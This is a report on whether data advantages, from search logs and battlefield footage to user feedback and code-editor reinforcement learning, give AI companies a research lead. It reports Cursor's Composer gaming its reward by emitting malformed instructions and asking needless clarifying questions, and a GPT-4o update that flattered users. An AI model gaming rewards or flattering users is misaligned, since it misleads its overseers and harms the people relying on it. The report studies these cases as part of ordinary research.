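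Researchers ran a field experiment with 2,354 Americans who search the web on a desktop computer. A browser extension recorded what the participants searched for and clicked on, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. They asked one group to choose a default search engine, and only 1.2 percent of the Google users chose Bing. They offered most of another group $10 to switch for two weeks, and 58 percent of the Google users did. After the two weeks, a third of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing without further payment. Many said it was better than they had expected.

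The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the paid users by having the extension reverse the order of its ordinary results, so that the best match came last on the page. Those users rated Bing's quality lower, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The margin of error is nearly 6 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to a drop of 9 points. Even 9 points is modest for such a severe change. People seem to stay with Google mainly because it is already there and because they have never given Bing a fair trial.

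To estimate how data affects search quality, the researchers used Bing's logs. They picked 43,991 search phrases that had not appeared on Bing in the previous year and followed them for another year. Bing learns from clicks, so if most people who type a phrase skip the first result and choose the third, Bing can move the third to the top. The researchers measured the click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicked the top result.

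The researchers counted only the changes in clicks that they could trace to a change in the top result, because a simple comparison of early and later searches would also reflect changes in who was searching. Someone who looks up a news event on the first day wants to read about it, while someone who looks it up a month later may only want to check a date and never click.

They fitted this curve to the logs:

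*r* = *a* + *β*(*n*^(1−*θ*) − 1)/(1−*θ*)

Here *r* is the click-through rate, *n* is how many times people have already searched for the phrase, and *a* is the rate with almost no data. If *θ* is 0, every search adds the same amount to the rate. As *θ* approaches 1, the curve becomes a logarithm, so every doubling of searches adds the same amount. The estimate of *θ* was about 0.95, with *β* at 0.0056, so each doubling of past searches, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000, raises the click-through rate by roughly half a percentage point.

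Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, or 13 more clicks per thousand searches. They compare their estimated curve with two earlier studies, which found gains of similar size. He et al. (2017) found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 on the curve. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a rise of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the five-thousandth, compared with 6.1 on the curve.

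The researchers then combined the two halves in a simulation. Giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's share of US desktop searches at 88.9 percent, and consumers gained about a cent each per year. Even if users also knew how good Bing was and could switch effortlessly, the data would lower Google's share by less than half a percentage point. Search does benefit from feedback from use, but each round of feedback is so small that the effect dies out almost at once.

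A logarithmic curve also means that a company with, say, eight times its rival's searches stays about a point and a half ahead however many searches both collect. If quality hit a ceiling instead, the gap would close.

The estimate of the value of data is less secure than the results of the experiment with users, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from one company's logs, without random assignment, and covers only new phrases, so applying it to popular ones is guesswork. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of quality, since people can click on a bad page. The result may understate the value of data for rare searches, for which a small search engine has the least data. On Bing, 38.7 percent of searches were for phrases that people had typed fewer than 100 times. The study has ties to both Microsoft, which supplied the logs, and Google, for which one of the researchers has consulted.

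Like the police footage, clicks help train a system for one task, in this case choosing which page to put first for a given phrase. This research does not test whether they also help a model reason or write software. Google had most of the world's searches in November 2022, when OpenAI, which had no search engine, released ChatGPT. Google has since built models that compete for first place, but its search business also gave it money and data centres, so its recovery does not show what the clicks contributed.

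### What Ukraine's battlefield data has trained

Evidence from the military comes mostly from case reports, in which a government or company describes what it built and how well it works. These reports are weaker evidence than the studies of police contracts and web search because they usually have no comparison group. They still matter because they cover newer systems and armies have data that nobody else can collect.

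Ukraine has the largest known collection of this kind that outsiders can train on. Its Avengers Labs platform holds about 5 million frames of combat footage, most of it from the army's battlefield software, DELTA. People have labeled the tanks, artillery, infantry and drones in these frames. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a detection system trained on them that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and spots 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Other models trained on the data steer a drone through the last part of its flight after the operator picks a target.

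A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, serves more than 100 Ukrainian companies, many of which are building drones that intercept other drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that one participant has automated 95 percent of the interception process. The ministry does not compare these systems with others trained without the data, and it has an interest in making the platforms look good. Still, millions of labelled pictures of tanks would very likely help a program find tanks.

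Other countries clearly value the data. Germany agreed on access in April 2026, and Britain signed a deal in August that made it the first foreign partner to use Avengers Labs (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British defence firms can train models there, but the data must stay inside the platform (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Ukraine charges nothing and receives licences to the resulting technology, according to a New York Times report relayed by Charter 97 (2026, *Украина открыла Западу пять миллионов кадров с фронта для создания ИИ-оружия*).

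A British pilot system that turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors uses Ukrainian data and will first guard a defence site in Britain, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The government hopes to extend it to airports, prisons and railways. If that works, data from a war will have helped with civilian security, much as police footage helped firms that sold to shops. In both cases, a machine monitors a place and identifies what is there, so the new use is similar to the old one.

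Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, argue that Ukraine's military data gives it bargaining power, though it cannot build frontier models. They add that the data loses value as the fighting changes, so partners need a continuing supply. They think frontier language models could also benefit from military data, because armies increasingly rely on them to rank targets and support decisions, while developers trained them largely on the open internet. Such data would make a language model better at military work, but there is no public sign that it has made one better at anything else.

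### What American defence contracts gave AI companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents released through a lawsuit, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the military now runs on its classified networks.

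The contracts could also have brought the companies data. The Intercept (2026) found that all four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of data and expertise. According to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, Anthropic said that it would build working prototypes on Defense Department data. But that is different from training a general model on the data. Companies have a strong reason not to put classified material into a model with millions of public users, because the model could leak it.

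The Pentagon wanted to change how OpenAI's models behave. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document called for a version with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. Refusing less often does not make a model more capable, although it may make it more dangerous.

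Anthropic's break with the Pentagon is the closest case here to a natural experiment. In early 2026 the company insisted on limits to using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI agreed at the end of February to put its models on the classified network, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's models still ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index in October and November.

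Anthropic kept its research lead for at least nine months after losing its largest military customer. That is too short to rule out a slower effect, and Anthropic had plenty of other customers. A company that relied on the government for most of its money could have fared much worse.

Military use may also have been too limited to teach the companies much, even if the contracts let them use the data. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on the Pentagon's AI portal or connect the portal to an inbox.

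Michael's account of the episode suggests that the reverse often happens, with research influencing contracts. He called relying on a single model a mistake because of the risk that its maker "hadn't kept up with the frontier". The Pentagon now buys from several companies so that it can switch when the lead changes.

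## Training experiments on what models learn from their users

A training experiment can isolate the effect of user data, whereas a government contract brings a company several benefits at once. Researchers take a finished model, train it further on conversations with users, and give it the same tests before and after. If its scores rise on tests that have little to do with the users' requests, the conversations have improved its general capability.

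Conversations are hard to train on because they come without grades. Ordinary users rarely say outright how good an answer was, but they do react to it. Someone who gets a poor answer may complain, rephrase the question or explain what was missing, and a programmer either keeps the suggested code or deletes it. All these experiments use such reactions in place of a grade, and they differ mainly in how much they rely on them.

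Users do at least give plenty of feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, including WildChat, whose logs come from people who agreed to share them in return for free use of OpenAI's models. In the later turns of a conversation, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer, and very little of it was praise.

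### Training a model on the user's next message

Users who complain about a response often also indicate what to change, as in "too long" or "that function doesn't exist." A language model can usually act on such a message within the same conversation, but the correction is lost when the conversation ends. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train the correction into the model.

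In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Training on this exchange takes four steps:

1. Take the model's answer and record the probability the model gave to each token, having seen only the question.
2. Add the user's reply to the prompt, as a future message that should guide the answer, and record the probabilities of the same tokens again.
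3. Give each token a score: log(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it).
4. Adjust the parameters so that, when the model sees only the question, tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the comma after YES had a probability of 0.7 before the complaint and 0.07 after it. Its score is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training lowers its probability sharply. If YES itself went from 0.5 to 0.6, its score is about +0.18, so training raises its probability slightly. After enough examples like this, the model should stop at YES without anyone complaining.

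This is a form of distillation in which the model is its own teacher. It needs no human judge or separate reward model. It also handles irrelevant messages fairly well. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 × 4, the scores for the email were close to zero, because the multiplication question barely changed how the model would write the email.

The method can only teach a model to do what it is able to do after seeing the user's reply. It can therefore correct many problems with formatting, tone and carelessness, but it is much less able to teach a model things it cannot do at all, unless the reply supplies the missing information, as a pasted error message sometimes does. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method amounts to maximising user satisfaction, which is a good guide to quality only where the user can judge the answer.

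### What 14,000 conversations changed

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat containing the roughly 3 percent of conversations with signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or a request for a correction. About 14,000 of these conversations included a user's reply to an answer, with some 50,000 such replies in total. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the original answers, so the models in the experiment learned from feedback on other models' answers.

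The researchers trained four small open-weight models and tested them on five measures. AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates how often an AI judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed rival's. IFEval checks whether answers obey precise instructions, such as a word limit. ArenaHard contains one set of difficult prompts, mostly in mathematics and coding, and a separate set of creative writing tasks. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. As a check, the researchers also trained the larger of the two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on a random sample of WildChat of the same size.

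| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after (filtered) | Qwen3-8B after (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

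The clearest gains are on AlpacaEval and IFEval. Both matter to anyone selling a chatbot, but they measure nearly the same thing the models learned from the complaints, which is to give people what they asked for in the form they wanted. The hard prompts and MMLU-Pro are much closer to tests of general capability, and on those the smaller model got slightly worse and the larger one slightly better.

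The changes on those two tests are also small. The hard-prompt test has 500 prompts, so the larger model's rise and the smaller model's fall each amount to fewer than ten prompts. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a gain of 0.8 points is about 96 more right answers, which is harder to attribute to chance. But training the same model on random conversations eliminated that gain and left its score on hard prompts below its starting point. The other two models, both versions of the open Olmo3-7B, each gained 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro.

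The random sample matters because it resembles the data a deployment lead supplies by default. A company with enough users can filter its logs and discard 97 percent of them, as WildFeedback does. It then has a good filter as well as a lot of traffic, but a rival with the same filter and a tenth of the traffic would still have plenty to train on.

Training on conversation logs can also make a model worse if the developer uses them carelessly. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the answers in the conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. Some of the answers came from older and weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The useful information in the data was mostly in the users' reactions.

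A second team, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern with a different method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They split each piece of feedback into parts and sorted the parts into three kinds. Corrections name something every good answer needs, such as a correct date. Preferences suit one occasion, such as explaining an idea through cooking. The rest give the model nothing reliable to learn. Using 15,000 examples of real feedback, they trained separate add-ons to the model on the corrections and the preferences. With Ministral3-14B, the larger of their two models, scores rose by about 3.8 points on IFEval and about 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and fell by 0.11 on MMLU-Pro.

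Li and colleagues attribute this to what people use chatbots for. Their real-user data was heavy on coding, looking things up and editing text, with little of the knowledge-intensive reasoning in MMLU-Pro. Poor feedback was another problem. They asked another model to judge whether each first piece of feedback was relevant, accurate, specific and actionable. Only 50.4 percent of the real feedback met all four conditions, against 97.0 percent of the feedback from a simulated user. Less than a fifth of the parts they extracted from real feedback named something every good answer needs. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how well the method works.

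### When complaints help and when they mislead

Liu and colleagues tried another way of using complaints. They collected prompts whose answers had annoyed users and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers, with or without the user's complaint as input. They also had it answer randomly chosen prompts. Then they trained two older open models, using 20,000 of these answers in each run.

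The scores below are for one of them, Vicuna-7B, with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people for testing. WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

| What Vicuna-7B trained on | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
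| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The complaints helped on the easy test but hurt on the hard one, where the model finished below its starting point. The other model, Mistral-7B, improved on both tests, but it scored much lower on WildBench after training on the complaints (31.8) than after training on plain answers to random prompts (56.2). Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at what people left unsaid, which is unhelpful when a request already spells everything out. The program they used to find complaints was also unreliable. Judged against their own labels, about four in ten of the messages it marked as feedback contained none.

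The row for random prompts may be the most important result for the question of research leads. Most of the improvement on WildBench came from copying a stronger model, and users' reactions contributed nothing to that part. Only a developer behind the frontier can improve this way, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that feedback is more useful than it looks and that the tests are at fault. They took 1,000 real cases in which a user had pointed out a problem, and asked models to revise the answer with and without the user's comment. A large model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the comment and 70 percent without it. A small model fixed it in 53 percent with the comment and 26 percent without it. For the cases where the comment made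 the difference, they asked a strong AI judge which revision was better. When the revisions came from the large model, the judge chose the one that had fixed the problem only 34 percent of the time.

This is a serious objection to any experiment that depends on an AI judge, including Liu and colleagues' and much of Kleine Buening and colleagues', but it has weaknesses too. The evidence for it also relies on an AI model, which decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. On the real conversations, that model agreed with human checkers only slightly better than chance. Revising one answer with a comment in view differs from training a model that will never see the comment again. And judge bias cannot explain the flat scores on MMLU-Pro, because each question there has one right answer.

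### Customers who say thank you for a failure

The scores in the two tables above come from training a model once, on a fixed set of old conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues also updated a model continually over 1,500 exchanges with simulated users, and it took on new preferences without losing earlier ones. A product that learns from its users would keep training for months, though, and its mistakes could accumulate. Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026) simulated this with 127 "lives" of very small models (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters). A model attempted 30 tasks each day and trained each night on the attempts a judge accepted. Kongsilp varied the judge.

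Most of the lives took place in a simulated online shop. When the judge knew whether the purchase was right, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved for about a week and then got worse. Five self-judged lives that ran for a full year ended with an average score of 5.

Kongsilp then built a separate program to interpret the shoppers' reactions, and gave the shoppers ordinary manners. One of them asked for loafers, got nothing, thanked the model "so much for trying" and left. The program classified this as full approval, so the model trained on the failure. In three of the five lives, the model stopped buying anything after one night of such lessons. A stricter version of the program, which first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict, kept four of five lives near the top score for two weeks.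 By day 60 those four had declined too, although few of their lessons were wrong, and Kongsilp does not know why.

The customer-service test is more troubling, because the program classified the customers' reactions correctly and the model still got worse. The model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer cannot see. When one customer asked it to cancel all their flights, it failed, but the customer said that everything was perfect. Of the conversations that the program accepted as successes, 80 percent were failures like this one. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the larger model completed fell from 23 percent to 4 percent.

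Models that trained only on real successes also did worse overall in customer service. About three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, which were easier for the models than retail tasks. The larger model improved from 28 to 35 percent on airline tasks but dropped from 32 to 10 percent on telecom tasks, which it had not trained on. So even correct feedback may narrow a model's abilities if it comes from an unrepresentative set of customers, and every company's customers are unrepresentative in some way.

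These models are tiny, the customers were simulated, and each customer-service condition had only three lives, none of which ran without training for comparison. The shop results mostly concern whether a model learns to press the button that completes a purchase. The exact numbers will not carry over to a frontier model, but the reason for the collapse could, because even a model that reads customers better cannot recover something they never knew.

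### Cursor's code suggestions

Companies with live products have far more data than any of these researchers. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, publishes unusually detailed accounts of how it uses its data. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company used those key presses for reinforcement learning.

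In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its score will suggest an edit only above that threshold. The company sets the threshold through the points it assigns.

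The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). The model improved mostly by interrupting people less with unwanted edits. That makes a better product, but it doesn't show that the new model could write code the old one couldn't.

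This kind of training does depend on having users, because the mathematics requires reactions to the current version of the model, and each round of training makes the old reactions out of date. Cursor therefore sends a new version to programmers, collects their reactions and trains again, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. A rival could buy old conversations but not fresh reactions to its own model, and a small company would take much longer to collect enough of them.

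### Composer and its two tricks

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. (Cursor says more recent versions start from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.) Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the usual training on simulated coding tasks works very well, but that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. So they train on real sessions. In each cycle, they turn billions of tokens of use into reward signals, update the model, and check it for regressions before release. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

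In a randomised comparison among users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often after this training. Users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3 percent faster.

Training also taught Composer two ways to raise its score without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any example with a malformed instruction, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by writing one on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed instructions as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

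Jackson and colleagues see an advantage here over simulated training, where a model that cheats gets a higher score and nobody objects, whereas real users who want their work done will object. That seems right for cheating that users notice, but the measures in the comparison have a similar weakness. If a model asks a question when it should attempt a hard edit, a larger share of its edits will survive, which looks like progress on the first measure. The published account gives no separate score for how hard the completed tasks were.

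The checks before release also don't test general capability. The one that Jackson and colleagues name is CursorBench, which the research group Epoch AI says uses tasks from real Cursor sessions, such as finding bugs and reviewing code. It is a sensible test for a coding product, but a model could improve on it every five hours without getting better at other subjects, such as chemistry.

The same pattern holds outside coding. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches to shoppers on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. In a ten-day comparison, the version with daily reinforcement learning from clicks got more clicks than the version without it. The test measured only results on Taobao.

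Cursor has since used its data to train Grok 4.5, which it developed jointly with SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, and released in July 2026. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* describes it as the company's first model built for more than software engineering, and says that training included trillions of tokens of interactions between programmers and AI agents. Cursor reported that the next version, Grok 4.6, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. This is the most promising public case of user data from one field helping to train a model that is strong in many.

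It still can't show what the user data contributed. The training mix for Grok 4.5 also included science and mathematics tasks, research papers and more reinforcement learning on difficult problems. Grok 4.6 had a longer extra training run with text that other models generated. Meanwhile SpaceX bought Cursor, which gave it access to what Cursor calls the largest fleet of GPUs (the chips that train AI models) in the world. Any of these could account for most of the gain, and Cursor has not published a version of either model trained without that data.

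### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI has far more users than Cursor, and in April 2025 it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had learned too much from them. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, which reached all users on 25 April, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

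OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

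Before the launch, OpenAI's usual tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched the model based on the users' response. By the Sunday after launch, the flattery was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

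The trial with users failed because, like the training, it measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please them was bound to do well. A larger trial would not have helped. More ratings average out careless clicks, but they don't remove the bias if people generally prefer agreement. A company that leads in users has many such ratings and needs other evidence to correct them, such as expert judgment or tasks with checkable answers, neither of which depends on having the most users.

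OpenAI still calls the thumbs signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also says that the five major updates it had made to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch focused on personality and helpfulness, the qualities that were also easiest to improve in the experiments with small models.

### What an experiment at the frontier would need

The academic experiments can isolate the effect of user data, but only on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and with thousands of conversations, while a large company has billions. It is unclear whether larger models would benefit more or less from user data. Kleine Buening and colleagues think that stronger models make better use of a user's reply, which would explain why their 8-billion-parameter model improved on hard prompts while their 4-billion-parameter model got worse. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' revision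 test, however, comments helped the small model more than the large one, because the large one had already found many of the mistakes. As models improve, fewer users will be able to tell them something they could not have worked out themselves.

Companies can run the experiment at full scale, but the results they publish are mostly about user behavior, such as kept edits, clicks and dissatisfied messages. Even a higher score on a general test would not show that users had given a company a research lead, because the company could have used the same chips to train the model on problems with checkable answers, which need no users. A fair test would train two copies of one strong model with the same amount of compute, one on user reactions and the other on checkable problems, and then test both in subjects the users never asked about.

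Cursor already does much of the work that a simpler experiment would require. It produces a new version of Composer several times a day and tests each one before release. If it added a non-programming exam such as MMLU-Pro to those tests, it would soon have hundreds of before-and-after scores.

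## Tests of whether skill in one field carries over to others

Police cameras and Cursor's programmers each supplied data about one kind of work. Such data can help produce a frontier research lead only if skill *transfers*, meaning that a model trained in one field also improves in largely unrelated fields. For example, skill would transfer if training a model to write better web pages also made it better at reading contracts or diagnosing rashes. Improvement at writing phone apps would be much weaker evidence, because that work is so similar to writing web pages.

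Researchers can test whether skill transfers by training a model on problems from one field and evaluating it on problems from others. Most recent experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

### Training in one field and testing in others

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, studied 18 open-weight models whose developers had disclosed what they used for reinforcement learning. They compared each with its starting model on 16 tests of mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance, and checking claims against tables). On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

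Individual results varied widely around the averages. Six of the 18 models improved outside their field, some of them by a lot. The 7-billion-parameter version of one coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 in coding and 24 elsewhere.

Those models also differed in how their developers had trained them, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They made three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. Using identical settings, they trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems and the third on 40,000 knowledge-intensive problems. They then tested each copy in all three fields.

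None of the three copies improved significantly on the other two fields taken together. The mathematics copy got better at programming, but both it and the programming copy got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. The knowledge copy improved in mathematics but got worse in its own field. Hu and colleagues think mathematics and code share a style of reasoning, with definite steps and strict rules, whereas legal and medical questions may have little in common even with each other.

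They also repeated the mathematics training with a different algorithm and with a different starting model.

| Starting model | Training algorithm | Change in mathematics (points) | Change in other fields (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model | GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 |
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model | DAPO | +3.96 | −1.27 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 |

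Hu and colleagues stress that the gap between the two columns is about 5 points every time. For general capability, though, it matters more whether the last column is positive or negative, and for Llama it is positive. DeepSeek's model had already learned step-by-step reasoning from R1, while Llama probably had more of it left to learn.

Other experiments report more transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one category of puzzle at a time and tested them on categories they had not trained on. Training on algorithms raised scores by 29.1 percent in algebra and 22.3 percent in geometry. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 percent, although the models did poorly at the games. All of these are short puzzles with definite answers, so the skills carried over only between similar kinds of task.

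Experiments have given conflicting results on whether mathematics training helps with coding. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), it improved puzzle scores but often lowered coding scores, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it raised coding scores in their controlled runs. Code training raised most other scores for a model that could already follow instructions, but had quite different effects on a model that had only been pretrained. How much skill carries over therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the fields.

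*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training in other fields raised scores most in mathematics, code and science, and did little for logic, simulation and tables. The paper's explanation is that the model had already learned a good deal of mathematics, code and science from pretraining text, and practice in almost any field helped it use that knowledge. If that's right, some apparent transfer is a model learning to apply what it already knew. That is a real gain in general capability, but a developer could get it from any decent set of practice problems, without leading in any particular field.

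All these models are far smaller than the frontier ones, and the experiments used textbook-style problems, which are cleaner than anything customers supply.

### Why code may differ from faces

Skill in coding could transfer to other fields, because a coding model is a language model also trained on legal and chemistry texts, and training it on code changes the same parameters it uses for everything else. A face-recognition program can't be tested on legal questions because it doesn't process words. It turns photographs into lists of numbers, and its training makes the lists for two pictures of the same person more similar.

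Coding skill also helps in other fields more directly, because a model can write a program to do something it does badly by itself. A model that makes mistakes in long division can write one line of code and run it. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes agents that had a code interpreter, practised only on mathematics and were then tested in other fields. The researchers gave every tool the same format and added a two-part reward to encourage habits that would not depend on the subject.

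Some of the clearest evidence that skill carries over between fields comes from robotics. In *Claude plays robotics*, published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several language models control simulated robots in different ways, including setting the joint forces directly and writing a Python program to do so. With a program, the best Claude models kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote programs about as good but were far worse at driving the motors directly. Coding skill therefore carried over to a field that seems to have little to do with software, but only up to a point, because no model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up, with or without a program.

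A coding lead could also speed up a laboratory's own AI research, whether or not the skill transfers to anything else.

### One ability or several

Models that score well in one field broadly score well in others, as one would expect if skill carries over easily. Epoch AI measured the rank correlation between pairs of tests, which is 1 when both tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Squaring 0.68 gives about 0.46, so a model's rank in one field accounts for a little under half of the variation in its rank in another.

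Even that is probably too high for comparing rivals. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, and some of the tests cover models from 2019 to 2025. Companies competing at the frontier release models within months of each other, so their order is much more likely to change from test to test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the abilities behind models' test scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

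The first component accounted for about half the variance. It gave fairly similar positive weights to tests as different as graduate science questions (0.30), fixing real software (0.23) and research-level mathematics (0.19), so Epoch AI calls it general capability. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The remaining components looked like noise.

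According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study, from 2023, found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one. The number depends on which tests and models are included. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may make a single common ability look slightly stronger than it is.

A large common component in scores doesn't show whether skill transfers between fields. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, abilities must be developed separately, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. A coding lead would help with every task in the deep world, but in the contingent world the developer would have to invest in the other abilities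 separately.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models at the time were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers are also spending heavily on practice tasks for particular industries, which would be odd if skill carried over without them. But as Epoch AI says, neither is strong evidence, because specialised training might also transfer well. By late 2026 Claude models ranked first on the much broader Artificial Analysis index. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's strength in coding had spread to other fields by then or whether Anthropic had trained its models for those fields directly.

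### General models moving into specialised fields

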